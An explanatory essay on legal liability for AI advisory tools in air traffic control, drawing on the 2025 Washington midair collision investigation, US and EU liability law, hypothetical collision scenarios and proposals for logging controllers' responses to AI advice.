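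FAA rules require controllers to issue a safety alert to pilots once they recognise that two aircraft are unsafely close. The controller still has to judge whether the danger is real, so the conflict alert does not create this duty by itself. NTSB staff (2026) told the board that the controller should have issued a safety alert, which might have allowed the crews to avoid the collision. An AI advisory such as "turn the helicopter left now" would make it harder for a controller to argue that the danger was unclear.

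### What the investigators found

The NTSB put the FAA first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to review it regularly or act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation.

The board found other causes too. The helicopter crew failed to keep clear of the jet, and the tower team lost situational awareness under a heavy workload. The Army had not made sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters, and the helicopter was flying above the maximum altitude for its route.

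Enough staff were on duty to split the airplane and helicopter positions, but the supervisor kept them combined. According to Wilson, the supervisor had been in that position for more than two hours and was probably less alert. The FAA's agreement with the union requires relief for controllers but not for supervisors.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The board found that newer equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. It recommended making the tower's conflict alerts show how serious a conflict is.

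### What the government admitted

Six weeks before the board announced its findings, the United States (2025) answered a lawsuit by the victims' families. It admitted that it had breached its duty of care and was liable for damages, but based this liability on the Army pilots' failure to see and avoid the jet.

The government also admitted that the tower controller had broken a rule on visual separation. When two aircraft are converging, this rule requires the controller to tell the second crew where the other aircraft is and that visual separation is in use. But the government denied that any negligence by the controllers had caused the accident.

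AP's *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025) reported that the government was liable partly because of the controller's violation. In its filing, however, the government admitted the violation but did not accept it as a cause of the collision.

This distinction may barely affect what the government pays, because the Army and the FAA are both part of it. It matters more for future cases about software, because if the pilots' negligence alone establishes liability, the court may never decide how a reasonable controller should have responded to the alert.

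The United States also said the jet's pilots failed to keep a proper lookout, and it wants any other parties at fault to share the cost. American asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that the families should seek compensation from the government, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge on D.C. mid-air crash cases tells lawyers to shut up*. In August 2026, American and PSA settled their own claims against the government over who should pay, according to Chiem's *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision* (2026). The judge has scheduled the trial for April 2027, according to AVweb's *Judge Sets 2027 Trial in Fatal D.C. Midair Collision Case*.

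The NTSB's conclusions will not decide that trial, because federal law keeps the board's accident reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use facts that its investigators gathered. The exclusion lets the board look for every correctable cause, including those for which nobody is legally liable.

Public accountability has moved faster than the courts. Senators questioned the FAA's conduct at a February 2026 hearing (Shepardson, 2026, *US senators criticize FAA for failures before helicopter collision*). The FAA has since barred controllers from relying only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. But in September the NTSB was still dissatisfied with the agency's response to a third of its 33 recommendations (Funk, 2026, *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision want*).

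### American law and AI advice

The Washington families are suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim damages for the negligence of government employees. Courts have applied it to controllers since the 1950s, when they held the government liable for a 1949 collision between an airliner and a fighter aircraft at the same Washington airport. Claimants must show that an employee was careless, so a software error alone does not make the government liable.

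The Act also has an exception for policy choices, called the discretionary function exception. Courts first consider whether the employee had a choice or whether a rule prescribed what to do. If the employee had a choice, courts then consider whether it was the kind that involves weighing policy considerations, such as safety against cost.

A controller who clears an aircraft into another's path is making an operational mistake, which the exception does not normally protect. The exception probably would protect the FAA's decision to buy SMART, or to introduce it in one region before another. But if a binding rule required a safety assessment before the launch and officials skipped it, the exception would not apply, because the rule left them no choice. Families could therefore find it easier to win a case over a controller's mistake than over the decision to install the software.

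The Act does not cover the negligence of independent contractors, so families would have to sue the software company separately. The company might then use the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a military helicopter. The company must show that:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the product met them
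- the company warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first condition could be hard to meet when the software is a learned model. If the FAA specified only that the software should find 99% of conflicts, the agency did not approve the particular weights that made the model miss one. Courts also disagree about whether the defence applies to civilian products.

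American product liability law varies by state, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In the aviation case *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), however, a federal appeals court treated a printed approach chart as a product and held its publisher liable for an error, even though the publisher had taken the faulty procedure from the government. By that reasoning, a company that turns official data into instructions could be liable for errors in the data.

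### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, which removes the doubt about its status. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, although a major software update can count as a new product. A provider that develops software for its own use can count as a manufacturer.

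Claimants must show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A bereaved family would find it hard to prove that a neural network was defective and caused the harm, so the directive lets courts help them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

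Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property used solely for business, so an airline could not use it to recover the value of a destroyed aircraft. Manufacturers can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

Claims that a controller or service provider was negligent still fall under each country's law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants by giving them access to evidence and, in some circumstances, presuming that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October.

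### One collision, four versions

In four hypothetical cases, aircraft A is at 35,000 feet and software proposes that it descend to 34,000 to avoid aircraft B. In three of them, the controller accepts and A collides with aircraft C. In the fourth, the controller refuses and A collides with B.

**The data were wrong.** A faulty sensor on C reports 33,000 feet when the aircraft is at 34,000. The controller and the software receive the wrong altitude, so accepting the descent is reasonable. The controller would be at fault only if there was a warning, such as C's pilot reporting the correct altitude by radio. Otherwise, the families would probably claim against C's operator or the sensor's maker. The software company could also be liable if its product should have detected the error, for example because C's reported altitude had suddenly jumped by 1,000 feet.

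**The model erred and the controller accepted its advice.** The data are correct, but the model overestimates how fast C, a heavily loaded cargo jet, can climb out of the way. The controller has a minute to check the advice and misses the error. In the United States, the government would be liable if a reasonable controller would have noticed the error. If most trained controllers would have missed it too, the families might have to rely on a claim against the software company, which could raise the contractor defence. In the EU, the families could claim the full amount from the manufacturer under the new directive, even if the controller was also careless. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the service provider.

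**The advice was right and the controller refused.** The controller turns aircraft B instead, but the turn comes too late. The refusal would look bad in court, but controllers in Westin's experiment refused a quarter of their own earlier solutions, so refusing advice is normal. The court should consider whether the turn was reasonable given the information available at the time. If it was careless, the state or service provider would probably pay. The manufacturer would have a good defence, unless the software had given so many false warnings that controllers had learned to ignore it.

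**The controller had no time to check.** The proposal appears 16 seconds before the deadline, but a proper check takes 40. The controller accepts it and overlooks C. The strongest claims are against the organisations that designed and introduced the system. The manufacturer may have sold a defective product if it knew that controllers would have to approve such late proposals. The service provider may have been negligent if simulator tests had revealed the problem. In the United States, however, the government could argue that introducing the system was a policy choice, which might leave families with only a weak claim about what the controller did in those 16 seconds.

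Criminal law could produce different results. A prosecutor in a country like Japan could charge the controller if there was evidence of carelessness, and having followed the computer's suggestion would not be a complete defence. American prosecutors rarely charge controllers for honest mistakes.

### The records that would separate them

From the radar track, the three versions in which A hits C could look identical. Investigators would need other records to tell them apart:

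| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Data the software received, with times | Whether C's altitude was wrong, late or missing |
| Model version and settings | Whether engineers can reproduce the advice |
| Everything on the controller's screen, including sounds | Whether the danger was visible, and what else needed attention |
| The controller's response and its timing | Whether the controller accepted, changed or refused the advice, and how long there was to decide |
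| Radio calls and number of aircraft | How busy the controller was |
| Earlier test results and complaints | What the manufacturer and provider already knew |

Engineers could run the saved model on the saved data to see whether it proposes the same descent. If it does, but no longer proposes it once they correct C's altitude, the wrong altitude probably caused the bad advice.

The time a controller takes to accept advice is hard to interpret. A controller who accepts after one second may not have checked the advice, or may already have chosen the same solution. A screen recording can show that a warning appeared, as at Haneda, but not that anyone noticed it.

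The Washington investigation shows how indirect the evidence about an alert can be. The NTSB heard the alert in the background of 18 radio transmissions made over half an hour, but could not treat these as 18 separate alerts. For the last 18 minutes it had recordings of the radar display, which showed five alerts.

Storage should not be an obstacle. A sector with 45 proposals an hour, day and night, would have about 394,000 a year. At one megabyte per record, that would take up less than 400 gigabytes.

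Control of the records is a harder problem, because the service provider and the manufacturer both have reasons to protect themselves. During the Washington investigation, the FAA refused to give the NTSB documents about its earlier decision to downgrade the tower, saying they were outside the investigation's scope. An independent body could hold a copy of the advisory log from the start. Lawmakers asked whether such a log exists for SMART in the letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, but this is still unclear.

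### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can end up absorbing the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame damages the person's reputation but leaves the reputations of the technology and the company behind it intact.

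In the version with 16 seconds to check, for example, the log would record that a licensed controller approved the fatal descent. That person would be easy to blame, even though the designers and managers had made a proper check impossible.

The real cases only partly support Elish. The Japanese case fits best, because prosecutors charged the two controllers even though their employer had given staff no rules on responding to conflict alerts. But after Überlingen, the Swiss court convicted managers and the Spanish courts held manufacturers liable. The Washington investigators listed the FAA's own decisions first among the causes. Controllers are also unlikely to pay damages themselves, so they mainly risk prosecution, discipline and public anger.

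A good argument for keeping one person responsible is that if the controller and the software are both responsible for separating two aircraft, each may leave the job to the other. The FAA described a similar problem between controllers and pilots in a 2022 bulletin that the NTSB quotes. It criticised controllers who tell pilots about each other and then think, "I have fulfilled my obligation," and reminded them that they still had to keep the aircraft apart.

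But this argument is about who should act before an accident, while Elish's is about who should be blamed afterwards. A centre can give the controller a clear duty to keep aircraft apart without making the controller take all the blame for an accident, because investigators can still conclude that the centre's managers made that duty impossible to carry out.

### The controllers' federation

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) sets out its policy in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025). It says that a controller's responsibility should fall as automation rises and the ability to intervene declines. Controllers should not be accountable, under this policy, for wrong data they could not verify or for a loss of separation that results from an automated system's resolution advisory. The policy also says they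 should be free not to use an AI tool until the question of liability is settled.

The principle is fair, but the policy's word "proportionally" is hard to apply because a controller might have full control over one proposal and almost none over the next from the same software. The time and information available to the controller would be a better guide than the system's general level of automation. IFATCA also acknowledges that courts, not its policies, will decide who is liable.

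IFATCA expects that controllers who reject advice because they are sure it is wrong will "most certainly" bear the liability if two aircraft then lose separation. If they are liable in that case but excused for accepting bad advice, they can protect themselves by accepting everything, which would remove the human check that regulators rely on. It is safer to judge acceptance and refusal by the same standard, which is whether a competent controller could reasonably have made that decision with the same time and information.

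### Assigning liability during design

ALIAS, a European research project in the early 2010s, developed a method for dealing with liability before a system enters service. Engineers already prepare a safety case, which sets out the evidence that a system is safe. ALIAS added a "legal case", in which lawyers, engineers and users work through possible accidents and identify who could be liable.

They first describe what the system does and which tasks belong to the controller, the software and others. They then imagine failures, such as a proposal that arrives too late, and work out how the law would treat each party. If the result seems unfair or nobody would accept it, they can change the design, procedures, training, contracts or insurance.

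The group might find that, for the 16-second proposal, the controller would take the blame for a decision the software effectively made. One remedy would be to hide proposals with less than 40 seconds left and show only the conflict. Another would be to let the software act alone in such cases, with the manufacturer and service provider agreeing in advance to share the cost of any errors.

This is cheaper than discovering the problem in court, and it can improve safety as well as fairness. However, the agreement binds only those who sign it, so victims could still sue anyone the law allows, and a prosecutor could still charge the controller.

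### Just culture and the log of refused advice

Aviation safety depends on people reporting their own mistakes. A controller who almost clears two aircraft to the same level may be the only person who knows, and will probably stay silent if reporting it could mean punishment. Under the principle of "just culture", employers should not punish honest mistakes but should act on gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts.

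EU Regulation 376/2014, which covers the reporting of aviation incidents, limits when employers can use a report against the person who made it or the people it mentions. These protections do not override national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still open a case.

Rules that protect voluntary reports may not cover an automatic log of AI advice, because nobody chooses to report what it contains. Controllers could reasonably fear that a manager will use the log to count how often they refuse advice, or that a lawyer will search it for a refusal after an accident.

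Such a search would often find a refusal, even if the refusal had nothing to do with the accident. Suppose a controller receives four proposals every five minutes and refuses one in five at random. By chance alone, about 59% of incidents (1 − 0.8⁴) would have at least one refusal in the preceding five minutes.

If controllers believe that each logged refusal could count against them, they may accept advice they doubt. The log would then make the system less safe, and its data would be less useful.

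Deleting the log would be worse, since a controller could also use it to prove that they had good reason to refuse or no time to check. A centre could keep the full record for investigators and give managers only figures for whole teams. It could also ban the use of refusal rates in performance reviews, and let controllers mark a refusal as "wrong data" or "better option" with one press when they have time. Courts could still obtain the records after a serious accident, so the centre should tell staff who can see the log, and why, before they start using the software.
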